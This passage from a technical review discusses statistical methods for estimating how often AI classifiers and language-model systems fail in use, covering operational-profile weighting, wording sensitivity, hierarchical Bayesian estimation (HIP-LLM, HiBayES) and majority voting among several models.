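The estimate also counts the frequency of common images twice if the dataset is a random sample of real use, as the authors assume. Such a sample already contains more of the common kinds of image, and the calculation then weights them by density as well. Suppose two equally large parts of the space account for 90% and 10% of use, with failure rates of 1% and 20%. The true $Q$ is 2.9%, but this calculation would give the common images almost 99% of the weight and return 1.2%.

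Dong and colleagues compared ordinary networks with networks after *adversarial training*, which uses images altered to fool them. The earlier estimates are from Zhao and colleagues:

| Network | Error on test data | 2021 estimate of $Q$ | Later estimate of $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 2.4% | 3.7% | 0.05% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 2.1% | | 0.02% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 8.5% | 23.4% | 31.5% |
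| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.3% | | 9.7% |

The two estimates for the ordinary MNIST network differ by a factor of 77, although the network has the same training and test errors in both papers. Double counting may explain part of the difference. The later estimate also uses 70,000 regions, which is the number of images in the whole dataset, including the 60,000 images used to train the network. Estimates that depend this much on the method can't support a claim about how often a classifier will fail in use.

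For CIFAR-10, adversarial training nearly doubled the test error but cut the estimated $Q$ by more than two thirds. That estimate depends on random noise spread evenly through each region. If real photographs contain much less noise, the ordinary network may be more reliable.

### Two robots and a hospital tool

Dong and colleagues simulated an underwater vehicle that inspects equipment and must recognise six objects, such as a pipe, an oil barrel and its own docking cage. They compressed each image of 256 × 256 colour pixels into eight numbers. Adversarial training reduced the recognition network's average precision (a detection score between 0 and 1) from 0.92 to 0.85 on test images, but also lowered its estimated misclassification probability. The different kinds of image were about equally common, so weighting by use made little difference.

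The ground vehicle was a real robot called Jackal, which had to recognise five traffic signs. Adversarial training reduced its average precision from 0.99 to 0.80, and from 0.99 to 0.52 for the one-way sign. The authors conclude that such a large loss of accuracy can outweigh the gain in robustness and make the system less reliable. They show the misclassification probabilities for both vehicles only as curves.

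Another assessment covered CORONET, a tool that uses only eleven inputs to predict how severe COVID-19 will be in patients with cancer. The method's estimate agreed with a simple estimate from 100,000 random samples. This is encouraging for systems with few inputs, but gives little evidence that the method works for images.

The method makes several assumptions that an ordinary weighted sum of test results doesn't need. It assumes that the data reveal the true minimum distance between classes, that every input in a region has the same correct label, and that inputs are spread evenly within the region. It also assumes that the network does better than random guessing in empty cells. The paper suggests re-estimating the distance between classes as new labelled data arrive, and asking people to label cells where the network may be doing badly.

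### From cells to kinds of task

Later researchers kept the weighted sum but chose larger subdomains. HIP-LLM, by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, uses named groups of tasks as the subdomains for language models. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) applies conservative Bayesian inference to a vehicle's classifier within one fixed part of its use.

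Small cells around known inputs would be hard to justify for text, because a small change in wording, such as "refund" to "no refund", can reverse the right answer. Two sentences with no words in common can also ask for the same thing. Zhao, the 2021 paper's lead author, now warns that similarity scores between texts don't prove that two requests are equivalent.

The cell method made robustness a part of reliability. A robust system gives the same answer when an input changes in ways that shouldn't matter. Reliability also requires the answer to stay correct, because a classifier that calls every picture a dog is perfectly robust but not reliable.

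### How users word the same request

Zhao's 2026 proposal for language models uses two distributions. The operational profile $P(d)$ gives the probability of each demand $d$, such as a customer asking why this month's bill is higher. A second distribution, $K_u(x \mid d)$, gives the probability that users in group $u$ express that demand as the exact input $x$. If $f(x)$ is the probability that the system fails on that input, then

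$$Q = \sum_d P(d) \sum_x K_u(x \mid d)\, f(x)$$

The inner sum is the failure rate for one demand across all the ways people phrase it. Zhao calls one minus this rate *local probabilistic robustness*. A calculator can be designed to treat "17+25" and "17 + 25" as identical, but nobody can guarantee that a language model will do the same.

For example, suppose 70% of customers who ask about a charge type the question neatly, 20% make typing errors and 10% dictate it to a phone that mishears some words. If the chatbot fails on 0.5%, 1.5% and 3.5% of these, its failure rate on charge questions is

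$$0.7 \times 0.5\% + 0.2 \times 1.5\% + 0.1 \times 3.5\% = 1.0\%$$

Tests with only neat questions would give 0.5%, half the true rate.

Zhao suggests learning $K_u$ from the edits users make to their requests, from naturally occurring alternatives, and from asking people to put a given request in their own words. The hard part is showing that the variations preserve the request and that their frequencies match real use.

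### How much wording matters

Sclar and colleagues found a gap of up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats for Llama-2-13B, which was an extreme case. According to the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), the same study found gaps of up to 56 points for GPT-3.5, but a median of 6.4 points across 53 tasks.

Newer models are still sensitive to wording. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the right answers. They grouped the changes by type and, for each benchmark, took the most damaging change of each type. The average losses of accuracy, in percentage points, include:

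| Model | Typing and spacing errors | Extra characters around the prompt | Added text | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

These are the worst changes of each type, so a typical user would see smaller losses. The paraphrases may also have been unusually easy, because another language model wrote them.

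More reasoning doesn't necessarily help. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.4 in "Thinking" mode lost an average of 14.7 points of accuracy to keyboard errors, the largest loss among the leading systems in the study, although the tests were small.

Some of the apparent sensitivity comes from the scoring. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models with twelve prompt templates and found that much of the variation came from rigid scoring that rejects correct answers when they are worded unexpectedly. The results varied much less when a language model judged the answers. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) analysed 140,000 answers from four models and found that differences in accuracy depended largely on whether a program could read the answer's format. A correct answer in an odd format is probably still a success for the billing chatbot, because a person reads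 it, but it may be a failure if another program has to read it.

It also matters whether a study reports an average or a worst case. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) used a model trained to write paraphrases that cause errors. On three sets of factual questions it had first answered correctly, GPT-5 got 4.5% to 9.8% of single paraphrases wrong, and its worst-case error rates were 12% to 25%. $Q$ depends on the average over the wordings people use. The worst case is more relevant to an attacker or to a customer who keeps rephrasing a question until the answer changes.

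Romanou and colleagues also split the variance of the results into differences between questions and differences between wordings of the same question, using the same identity as for the refund disputes. Wording accounted for up to half of the variance. They ran each test once, so this share includes any randomness in the model's answers. Even if wording accounts for half of the variance, results for two wordings of the same question have a correlation of 0.5. By the formula for clusters, testing ten wordings of each of 100 questions then gives only as much precision as about 180 independent tests. An assessor who can run 1,000 tests would get a more precise estimate from 1,000 different questions, each with one randomly chosen wording.

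### Counting variation only once

An assessor should adjust for untidy wording only if the test questions don't already include it. If the phone company tests a random sample of its customers' real questions, about 20% will contain typing errors and 10% will be dictated, so the measured failure rate will already be about 1.0%. Adding half a percentage point would raise the estimate to 1.5% and count the same failures twice. If the test questions are all neat, the measured rate will be only 0.5%, and the adjustment is necessary.

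The formula "reliability = generalisability × robustness", which both cell papers offer as a rough guide, needs the same care. Studies often measure robustness only on inputs that the system first got right. Multiplying that figure by accuracy on unaltered inputs gives the chance of being right on both the original and an altered version. The product understates accuracy on altered inputs because it leaves out cases where the system fails on the original but succeeds on the altered version. If the accuracy comes from a random sample of real inputs, the assessor shouldn't multiply it by anything.

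### When the variation is unknown

Often nobody knows how common each variation is. The assessor can then find the worst plausible mix. Suppose the phone company knows only that at most 40% of charge questions contain typing errors and at most 15% are dictated. With the same failure rates as before, the worst mix is 45% neat questions, 40% with typing errors and 15% dictated, which gives an overall failure rate of 1.35%.

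Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, developed a version of this for images. Let $\varepsilon$ be random noise added to an image $x$ with correct label $y$, and let $h$ be the classifier. Their measure is the lowest probability of a correct answer over a set $\mathcal P$ of noise distributions:

$$\min_{\omega \in \mathcal P}\; P_{\varepsilon \sim \omega}\big(h(x+\varepsilon) = y\big)$$

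The result can't be higher than the result for any single distribution in the set, or lower than the result against an attacker who picks the worst noise for each image. If the set includes every possible distribution, it equals the result against the attacker. The choice of set therefore determines how cautious the claim is.

Wang and colleagues search for the minimum by training a small network to generate noise that makes the classifier fail. They tried this on ResNet18, an image classifier that correctly classified 87.7% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images. Of the images it got right, it still classified 95% to 97% correctly under three standard kinds of noise, 76.3% under the learned noise, and about 3% or less under deliberate attacks.

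The 76.3% is more cautious than the usual assumptions, but the true minimum is lower. It comes from a search over noise that could depend on both the image and its label. When the researchers let only the mix of noise types depend on the label, the result was 64.9%. The broader search covers every distribution in the narrower one, so its true minimum can't be above 64.9%. It evidently missed worse noise within its range, so an assessor can't treat its result as a guaranteed lower limit.

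Zhao proposes the same approach for language models, with a set of plausible distributions of wording in place of noise. Wang and colleagues tested their version only on images, where a limit on pixel changes defines the set. For text, someone would first have to decide which rewordings are plausible and preserve the request.

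## How can uncertain accuracies and prior beliefs be carried into the system figure?

The weighted sum needs a failure rate for every subdomain, but ten tests give only a rough estimate of each. Bayesian statistics describes that uncertainty as a probability distribution over the possible failure rates. The assessor updates a prior with the test results to get a *posterior*, the distribution that expresses belief after the tests. The weighted sum then combines the subdomain posteriors into a posterior for the system failure probability $Q$.

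### One subdomain

The usual prior for a failure rate is a *Beta distribution*. It has two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and its mean is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. If the system fails $f$ of $N$ independent tests, Bayes' theorem gives another Beta distribution:

$$q \mid f, N \;\sim\; \text{Beta}(\alpha+f,\; \beta+N-f)$$

The prior therefore acts like $\alpha$ failures and $\beta$ successes that the assessor saw before testing. Statisticians call this the *Beta-binomial model*, because the number of failures in $N$ independent tests has a binomial distribution.

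Suppose the phone company's chatbot fails 1 of 10 tests on roaming questions. With the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), the posterior is Beta(2, 10). Its mean is 16.7%, and its *90% credible interval* is 3.3% to 36.4%. Unlike a confidence bound, this interval gives the probability that the failure rate lies within a range, but it depends on the prior. An assessor who starts with Beta(2, 38), a belief that the rate is about 5% with the same weight as 40 tests, gets a mean of 6% from the same ten tests.

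The model also gives the expected run reliability for $n$ demands from this subdomain:

$$E[R(n)] = \frac{B(\alpha+f,\; \beta+N-f+n)}{B(\alpha+f,\; \beta+N-f)}$$

where $B$ is the Beta function, which most statistical software includes. With the uniform prior, the chatbot has a 26% chance of answering ten roaming questions in a row correctly. Putting the mean of 16.7% into $(1-q)^{10}$ would give only 16%, which is the effect of uncertainty that Strigini and Wright described.

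### Borrowing evidence from related subdomains

Ten tests say little about roaming, but the company may have thousands of results on other questions about phone plans. *Partial pooling* uses them. It assumes that the failure rates in a domain cluster around a common mean $\mu$, with a strength $\nu$ that says how tightly:

$$q_k \mid \mu, \nu \;\sim\; \text{Beta}\big(\mu\nu,\; (1-\mu)\nu\big)$$

If $\mu$ and $\nu$ are known, the posterior mean for subdomain $k$ is

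$$\frac{f_k+\mu\nu}{N_k+\nu} \;=\; \frac{N_k}{N_k+\nu}\cdot\frac{f_k}{N_k} \;+\; \frac{\nu}{N_k+\nu}\cdot\mu$$

This is a weighted average of the subdomain's own measured rate and the domain mean. Suppose $\mu$ is 4% and $\nu$ is 40. The ten roaming tests, one of which failed, then get a fifth of the weight, and the estimate for roaming is (1 + 1.6)/50, or 5.2%. If the company had run 1,000 roaming tests with 100 failures, the estimate would be 9.8%, close to the measured 10%. The more tests a subdomain has, the less the domain mean affects its estimate.

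### HIP-LLM step by step

In practice nobody knows $\mu$ and $\nu$. HIP-LLM, whose name stands for "hierarchical imprecise probability", estimates them from all the test results in a domain. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues write the model in terms of success rates. The version here swaps success and failure to match the rest of the notation. In each domain, $\mu$ and $\nu$ have priors of their own:

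$$\mu \sim \text{Beta}(a, b), \qquad \nu \sim \text{Gamma}(c, r)$$

The Gamma distribution covers all positive numbers and has a mean of $c/r$ here. The test results update both priors through the probability of the observed failures:

$$P(f_1, f_2, \dots \mid \mu, \nu) = \prod_k \binom{N_k}{f_k}\, \frac{B\big(f_k+\mu\nu,\; N_k-f_k+(1-\mu)\nu\big)}{B\big(\mu\nu,\; (1-\mu)\nu\big)}$$

The closer together the measured failure rates in a domain are, the more plausible large values of $\nu$ become and the stronger the pooling gets.

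Each domain has its own $\mu$ and $\nu$, and the model treats the domains as independent. A bad result in Python therefore raises the estimated failure rate for C++ but has no effect on the estimate for legal questions.

Few assessors could justify exact values for $a$, $b$, $c$ and $r$, so HIP-LLM lets them give a range for each. This is the "imprecise" part, since *imprecise probability* means working with a set of distributions instead of one. The experiments use 1 to 12 for $a$ and $b$, and 1 to 25 for $c$ and $r$. The calculation then runs as follows:

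1. Choose one combination of $a$, $b$, $c$ and $r$ for each domain.
2. Draw a $\mu$ and a $\nu$ for each domain from their posterior.
3. Draw a failure rate $q_k$ for each subdomain from Beta($f_k+\mu\nu$, $N_k-f_k+(1-\mu)\nu$).
4. Calculate the weighted sum $Q$ from these rates, and $(1-Q)^n$ if the claim is about a run of $n$ demands.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several thousand times (3,000 in the experiments) to get a posterior for $Q$.
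6. Repeat everything with other combinations and record the lowest and highest results. This range is the *envelope*.

Simulation is necessary because the distribution of a weighted sum of Beta-distributed quantities has no simple formula. Calculating the sum within each draw also preserves the dependence between subdomains in the same domain, whose rates tend to be high or low together because they come from the same $\mu$ and $\nu$. Adding up the upper limits of separate subdomain intervals would give too high a limit for $Q$, because the rates are unlikely to all be at their limits at once.

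Ranges for a prior's parameters can include beliefs that the assessor never meant to express. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues describe an expert who thinks a model succeeds on 80% to 90% of reasoning tasks. They translate this into 8 to 18 imaginary successes and 2 to 4 imaginary failures. But 8 successes and 4 failures give a mean of 67%, well below the expert's range. It would be safer to set ranges for the mean and the total number of imaginary tests, and then check every combination of their endpoints.

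### Why the envelope is not a credible interval

Consider the ten roaming tests again, but with a set of priors in which $\alpha$ and $\beta$ can each be anything from 1 to 3. The posterior mean is then between 14.3% and 28.6%, and the probability that the failure rate is below 20% is somewhere between 25% and 77%. These are envelopes. The assessor has not said that any prior in the set is more believable than another, so there is no probability that the right answer lies in the middle of the range, or in the range at all. (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use the same set of priors for a coin that comes up heads three times in ten. They print a range of 0.31 to 0.38 for the mean, but their formula gives 0.29 to 0.43.)

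With 1,000 tests and 100 failures, the envelope of means shrinks to between 10.1% and 10.3%, because the data outweigh every prior in the set. The 90% credible interval under the uniform prior is still 8.6% to 11.7%, so reporting the envelope as a margin of error would greatly overstate the precision of the estimate. The same is true of the imprecise Dirichlet model for weights.

HIP-LLM also reports a wider range, from the lowest 5th percentile under any prior in the set to the highest 95th percentile. Under every prior in the set, the true value has at least a 90% probability of being in this range, so it is the better range to quote.

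Even this range may be too narrow, because the program doesn't try every prior. In the experiments it tried 160 combinations for each of two domains and at most 512 of the 25,600 possible pairings, so it could easily have missed the most extreme results.

### Miller's error bars and HiBayES

The method in Miller's 2024 report for Anthropic needs no priors. It treats a benchmark as a sample of questions and puts a confidence interval around the score. The interval relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results is roughly normally distributed, so it works badly with few tests or few failures.

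Miller also recommends comparing two models on the same questions and analysing the difference question by question. Suppose two chatbots each fail 20% of the same 500 conversations, and their failures have a correlation of 0.5 because some conversations are hard for both. The difference between their failure rates has a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points, but an assessor who ignored the pairing would calculate 2.5 points.

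In one of the HIP-LLM experiments, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues scored Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same 257 basic Python tasks under two definitions of success. It solved 47.1% when only its first attempt counted and 49.4% when one good attempt in three was enough, a difference of about six tasks. The two envelopes overlap a lot, and the researchers conclude that the definition of success makes only a moderate difference. But overlap is the wrong test for paired scores like these, since three attempts at a task can't have a lower chance of success than one. A user who can't tell which of the three programs is right also gains nothing from the looser definition.

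*HiBayES* (2025), a statistical framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), is closer to HIP-LLM. AISI designed it for evaluations whose results have several levels, such as tests of AI agents. It uses partial pooling, but with one uninformative prior, so it produces a single posterior.

| | Miller | HiBayES | HIP-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related tests | Wider error bars for clusters | Partial pooling | Partial pooling |
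| Prior | None | One, uninformative | A set, which can express expert beliefs |
| Operational profile | Test data assumed representative | Test data assumed representative | Explicit weights |
| Result | Confidence interval | One posterior | Envelope of posteriors |

An assessor can easily add the missing explicit weights, either by putting Miller's standard errors into the stratified formula or by multiplying each subdomain rate in a HiBayES draw by its operational weight. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues give HiBayES the same weights as HIP-LLM when they compare the two. HIP-LLM therefore differs mainly in using a set of priors, which matters only when there are few tests.

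### A simulation with a known answer

To compare the methods, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues invented a system with two domains of two subdomains each and a true success probability of 0.586. They generated artificial results for a small test campaign, with 100, 500, 1,000 and 300 tests in the four subdomains, and for one ten times as large. They analysed the results with three sets of weights: the true weights, the true weights randomly changed by up to 20%, and weights proportional to the number of tests.

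The simplest method is a separate Beta-binomial model for each subdomain with a uniform prior. It gave these median estimates of the success probability:

| Weights | Small campaign | Error | Large campaign | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to tests | 0.5733 | 0.0127 | 0.5907 | 0.0047 |
| True weights changed by up to 20% | 0.5740 | 0.0120 | 0.5887 | 0.0027 |
| True weights | 0.5782 | 0.0078 | 0.5928 | 0.0068 |

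In the large campaign, the true weights gave the worst estimate. This can happen because error comes from both chance in the tests and the weights, and using the true weights removes only the error from the weights. The system happened to do slightly worse than its true success probability in the small campaign and slightly better in the large one. The changed weights lowered the estimate by about 0.4 percentage points both times, which moved it further from the truth in the small campaign and closer to it in the large one.

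The phone company's errors could also happen to cancel out. Suppose its chatbot fails 7 of 500 charge questions, or 1.4%, although the true rate is 1%, and fails 20% of refund disputes, which matches the true rate. The correct weights give an estimate of 2.33%. If the company mistakenly puts refund disputes at 3% of use instead of 5%, it gets 1.96%, almost exactly the true 1.95%.

An error of 0.0068 is also unremarkable. The 90% interval for the large campaign with true weights implies a standard deviation of about 0.0055, so an error at least this large would occur in roughly one campaign in five. The standard deviation is lower, at 0.0035, when weights are proportional to the number of tests, because every test then counts equally, while the true weights rely more on subdomains with few tests. The true weights still have an advantage, because more tests reduce chance error but not the error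 from wrong weights.

The paper reports only one small and one large campaign, too few to rank the weights or the methods. A proper comparison would generate perhaps a thousand campaigns, each with new random changes to the weights, and report each method's average error and how often its 90% interval contains the true value. It should also include systems whose subdomains differ more, because here even the weights proportional to the tests changed the estimate by only 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points.

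With the true weights, the other methods gave similar results:

| Method | Error, small campaign | Error, large campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Separate models, uniform prior | 0.0078 | 0.0068 |
| Separate models, priors centred on the truth | 0.0064 | 0.0066 |
| HiBayES | 0.0110 | 0.0069 |
| HIP-LLM | 0.0044 to 0.0122 | 0.0063 to 0.0076 |

Priors centred on the right answer reduced the error in the small campaign, but no real assessor has such priors. The researchers acknowledge that wrong priors would not have helped.

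The small campaign also shows why a range of medians is not a margin of error. With the true weights, HIP-LLM's medians run from 0.5738 to 0.5816, which excludes the true success probability of 0.586, while its 90% interval of 0.5446 to 0.6100 includes it. HIP-LLM nevertheless suggests the lowest median as a worst-case estimate for cautious decisions. Under the prior that produces this median, there is a 50% chance that the true success probability is lower. The lower end of the 90% interval would be a much more cautious choice.

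### Medians outside their own intervals

Two of HIP-LLM's results for the large campaign are impossible:

| Weights | Range of medians | 90% interval | Midpoint of interval | Median from separate models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to tests | 0.5860–0.5866 | 0.5846–0.5968 | 0.5907 | 0.5907 |
| True weights changed by up to 20% | 0.5752–0.5764 | 0.5794–0.5978 | 0.5886 | 0.5887 |
| True weights | 0.5784–0.5797 | 0.5832–0.6024 | 0.5928 | 0.5928 |

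A median lies between the 5th and 95th percentiles of its distribution. The 90% interval runs from the lowest 5th percentile to the highest 95th percentile, so it must contain every median. In the last two rows, however, it contains none of the medians. The journal's accepted manuscript, dated March 2026, has the same numbers.

The intervals are probably right and the printed medians wrong, because the intervals' midpoints almost exactly match the medians from the separate models. The text also says that all the methods gave nearly identical medians in the large campaign, which is true of the midpoints but not of the printed medians.

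This also casts doubt on the first row, where HIP-LLM's error appears to be almost zero. If HIP-LLM's true median is near the midpoint, the error is about 0.0047, the same as for the simplest method. The large campaign would then provide no evidence that HIP-LLM is more accurate than a separate Beta-binomial model for each subdomain.

### When one subdomain is unlike the rest

Pooling helps if related subdomains really have similar failure rates, and does harm if they don't. Suppose again that the domain mean is 4%, the strength is 40 and the company runs ten roaming tests. The table compares the typical (root-mean-square) error of the roaming estimate for two possible true rates:

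| True failure rate on roaming | Own tests only | With pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.9 points | 1.6 points |
| 30% | 14.5 points | 21.0 points |

If roaming is much like the other questions, pooling cuts the error to less than a quarter of what it would be without pooling. But if the chatbot fails on 30% of roaming questions, the pooled estimate is 9.2% on average. With roaming at 5% of use, that makes the estimate of $Q$ about one percentage point too low, when the phone company's $Q$ was only 2%. Pooling understates the failure rate of the weakest subdomain, which is the one that most needs attention.

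HIP-LLM estimates the pooling strength instead of fixing it at 40, which gives some protection against pooling dissimilar subdomains too strongly. If a subdomain has many tests and an unusual failure rate, the estimated strength falls. But ten tests may not reveal that a subdomain is unusual. Even with a true failure rate of 30%, there is a 15% chance that the chatbot fails at most one of the ten. A domain with only two subdomains, as in HIP-LLM's assessment of the four models and in the simulation, also gives very little information about how much subdomains vary, so the estimated strength depends mostly on the prior.

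Those experiments also provide little evidence about the benefits of pooling. Their ranges allow a prior mean of at most 25 for the strength. At that strength, the 257 basic Python tasks would have 91% of the weight in their own estimate, and the 1,000 data-science tasks nearly 98%. A better test of pooling would use many subdomains with a handful of tests each.

If an assessor has a specific reason to expect problems in one subdomain, such as roaming answers that depend on a separate database, they should leave that subdomain out of the pool. Otherwise, it helps to calculate the estimate with and without pooling. If the two results differ greatly, the claim depends on the assumption that the subdomains are similar, and a few dozen more tests in the right subdomain could replace that assumption.

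### Independent domains

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues treat coding and law as independent, arguing that they need different skills and that models learn them from largely separate data. This is debatable, because the same underlying model handles all domains, and a generally weak model may be bad at both.

The system interval is narrower if beliefs about the domains are independent than if they are positively correlated. With ten equally weighted domains, each with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, the standard deviation of $Q$ is 1.3 points under independence. It rises to 3.4 points if each pair has a correlation of 0.7, because the errors average out less.

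The correlation between beliefs about different domains mostly disappears with enough tests. Suppose that before testing, an assessor's beliefs about the failure rates in two domains have a correlation of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points each. If the failure rates are around 10%, the correlation is still 0.73 after nine tests in each domain, but falls to 0.08 after about 900. Assuming independence is therefore reasonable for well-tested domains but risky where the estimates depend mostly on the prior.

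The set of priors partly makes up for this. HIP-LLM allows any combination of priors across domains, including the most pessimistic prior for every domain at once. The lower and upper limits for the mean of $Q$ are therefore weighted sums of the domains' limits. The range between them doesn't narrow just because there are many domains, although the intervals under each single prior still do.

Grouping related domains under one larger domain would give them a shared mean and strength, but it would also bring back the risk of pooling domains that aren't alike.

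### Fixed weights

HIP-LLM allows the operational weights to be either fixed numbers or probability distributions, but every experiment uses fixed weights, and the theorems about run reliability explicitly treat them as constants. The researchers had no usage records. They regard estimating the operational profile as a separate problem and leave uncertain and changing profiles to future work. Zhao, one of the researchers, still lists changing profiles as a research task in his 2026 article.

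To include uncertainty about the usage weights, the program would draw them as well as the failure rates each time it computes the sum. The weights could come from a Dirichlet distribution updated with a usage log. If the assessor can only name a range of plausible usage profiles, the program can repeat the calculation for each one and add the results to the envelope.

Leaving this step out can make the estimate look much more certain than it is. In the phone company's earlier example, with 11,000 tests and a log of 1,000 conversations, treating the weights as exact would reduce the calculated standard deviation of $Q$ from 0.17 to 0.11 percentage points.

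In the simulation, the analysis also treats the changed weights as exact, so the intervals don't allow for errors in them. This matters little in the large campaign, because the simplest method's 90% interval extends 0.9 points either side of its centre and the weights shift the estimate by only 0.4 points. With ten times as many tests as that, the interval would extend less than 0.3 points either side but the shift would be the same, so the 90% interval would contain the true value only about one time in five.

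## How does the calculation change when several AI components work together?

The calculation stays the same if the assessor can test a system of several AI components as a whole. The assessor measures how often the complete system fails in each subdomain and puts those rates into the weighted sum. But a developer may have test results only for the separate components, or may want to know whether adding a component would help before building anything. In either case, the assessor has to calculate the system's failure probability from those of its components.

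### Combine first, then weight

Suppose a company sends every question to two chatbots, and the customer gets a bad answer only if both fail. Half of the questions are easy and half are hard. Each chatbot fails on 1% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones, which averages 20.5%. Multiplying the two averages gives a joint failure rate of 0.205 × 0.205, or 4.2%. But even if the chatbots fail independently on easy questions and independently on hard ones, the true rate is almost twice as high:

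$$0.5 \times 0.01^2 + 0.5 \times 0.40^2 = 8.0\%$$

The averages mislead because a failure by one chatbot is a strong sign that the question is hard. After the first chatbot fails, the second fails 39% of the time, not 20.5%. The assessor therefore has to combine the components within each subdomain, and only then apply the operational weights. For two components A and B that fail independently within each subdomain,

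$$\sum_k p_k\, q_k^A q_k^B = Q_A Q_B + \sum_k p_k\,(q_k^A - Q_A)(q_k^B - Q_B)$$

The last term is the covariance of the two failure rates over the subdomains. It is positive when the components tend to have higher failure rates in the same subdomains.

Multiplying averages isn't always too optimistic. The direction of the error depends on how the components are connected:

| The system fails if | Averages combined | Subdomains combined first |
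|---|---|---|
| Both of two components fail | 4.2% | 8.0% |
| At least two of three components fail | 10.9% | 17.6% |
| Either of two components fails | 36.8% | 33.0% |

In the last row, each component does a necessary step. When components fail on the same demands, the system fails less often than if their failures were spread over different demands, because each demand can only fail once. In the first two rows, the extra components protect against failure, but less than the averages suggest. A majority vote of three such chatbots would reduce the failure rate only from 20.5% to 17.6%.

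The error also depends on the share of questions that are hard. If only 5% are hard, each chatbot fails on 2.95% of all questions, and multiplying the averages gives 0.09%. The correct figure is 0.81%, about nine times as high.

### Why separately written programs fail together

Software engineers met this problem when they tried to make critical systems safer by having several teams write the same program. They hoped that programs written separately would also fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this is unlikely. In their model, each team's program is a random draw from all the programs that teams might write. Let $\theta(x)$ be the share of those programs that fail on demand $x$, which later researchers called its difficulty. Two randomly drawn programs both fail on a random demand with probability

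$$E[\theta^2] = E[\theta]^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\theta)$$

The first term is the answer under independence. The second is zero only if every demand that arises in use is equally difficult.

In one of Eckhardt and Lee's invented examples, the average program fails on 0.02% of demands. If the programs failed independently, a majority vote of five would bring the failure probability below one in a billion. With the variation they assume in how difficult the demands are, reaching that level takes seventeen programs. Adding programs can also make the system worse. If 60% of all possible programs fail on some kind of demand, a larger group is more likely to have a wrong majority on those demands.

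Experiments show that failures are dependent, but also that voting can help. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million test cases. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Still, systems that took a majority vote of three versions were on average ten times as reliable as single versions. Some of these systems were considerably less reliable than some single versions, so the average is a poor guide to the reliability of any particular system.

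A developer can try to choose components with different weaknesses. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs written by different methods, which replaces the variance with a covariance. The covariance can be negative, meaning that the components fail together less often than independence predicts. If the second chatbot failed on 40% of easy questions and 1% of hard ones, the pair would fail together on 0.4% of questions, a tenth of what independence predicts. However, Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance for a real system. They also warned that a component with different weaknesses can be a bad choice if it is much less reliable overall.

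### Differences that the subdomains miss

The 8.0% may still be too low, because some hard questions are harder than others. Suppose each chatbot fails on 10% of one half of the hard questions and 70% of the other half. Each still fails on 40% of hard questions on average, but the two fail together on 25% of them instead of 16%, and the joint failure rate for all questions is 12.5%.

Littlewood and colleagues write the joint failure probability as the sum of three terms: the product of the components' average failure probabilities, the covariance between subdomains, and the average covariance within them. Combining the components' failure probabilities within each subdomain captures the covariance between subdomains but leaves out the covariance within them. Because the omitted covariance is usually positive too, they suggest that a regulator treat the combined figure as the lowest failure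 probability the developer can claim. The true probability may well be higher.

### A vote among three models

In November 2026, *More Agents, More Reliable?* applied this order of calculation to groups of language-model agents. The method starts with a range for each agent's failure probability in each subdomain, which comes from HIP-LLM. It then works out how often a majority vote fails in that subdomain. If three agents fail independently with probabilities $a$, $b$ and $c$, at least two of them fail with probability

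$$\Phi_k = ab + ac + bc - 2abc$$

The rule that combines the answers can also fail, with probability $v_k$. The system's failure rate in the subdomain is therefore

$$q_k = v_k + (1-v_k)\,\Phi_k$$

To allow for shared causes, the researchers assume that some fraction $\gamma$ of the best agent's failures come from a cause that makes all three agents fail at once, and that the agents' other failures are independent. The usual weighted sum over subdomains then gives a range for $Q$.

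The test case was the system that looks up chemicals' official hazard statements. One agent finds the right page on the European Chemicals Agency's website, another turns it into images, and a third reads the images and lists the statements. The researchers tested only the reading step, using saved pages for the nine chemicals. Three of the 270 calls failed for technical reasons, leaving 267 usable runs. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the official list exactly.

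With the declared weights of 20% for chemicals with one statement and 80% for those with several, the results were:

| | Failures, one statement | Failures, several statements | Range for $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 20 | 0 of 70 | 0.0005–0.0361 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 of 18 | 7 of 69 | 0.0822–0.1263 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0 of 20 | 30 of 70 | 0.3390–0.3769 |
| Vote, calculated from the three models | | | 0.0357–0.0620 |
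| Vote, fitted to the observed votes | 0 of 20 | 1 of 70 | 0.0120–0.0499 |

The calculated vote is much better than Gemini or Qwen alone, but almost its whole range is above GPT-5-mini's. The two weaker models can outvote the strongest one, and under independence they fail together on about 4% of chemicals with several statements. By the formula for $\Phi_k$, voting beats the best agent only if

$$a > \frac{bc}{bc+(1-b)(1-c)}$$

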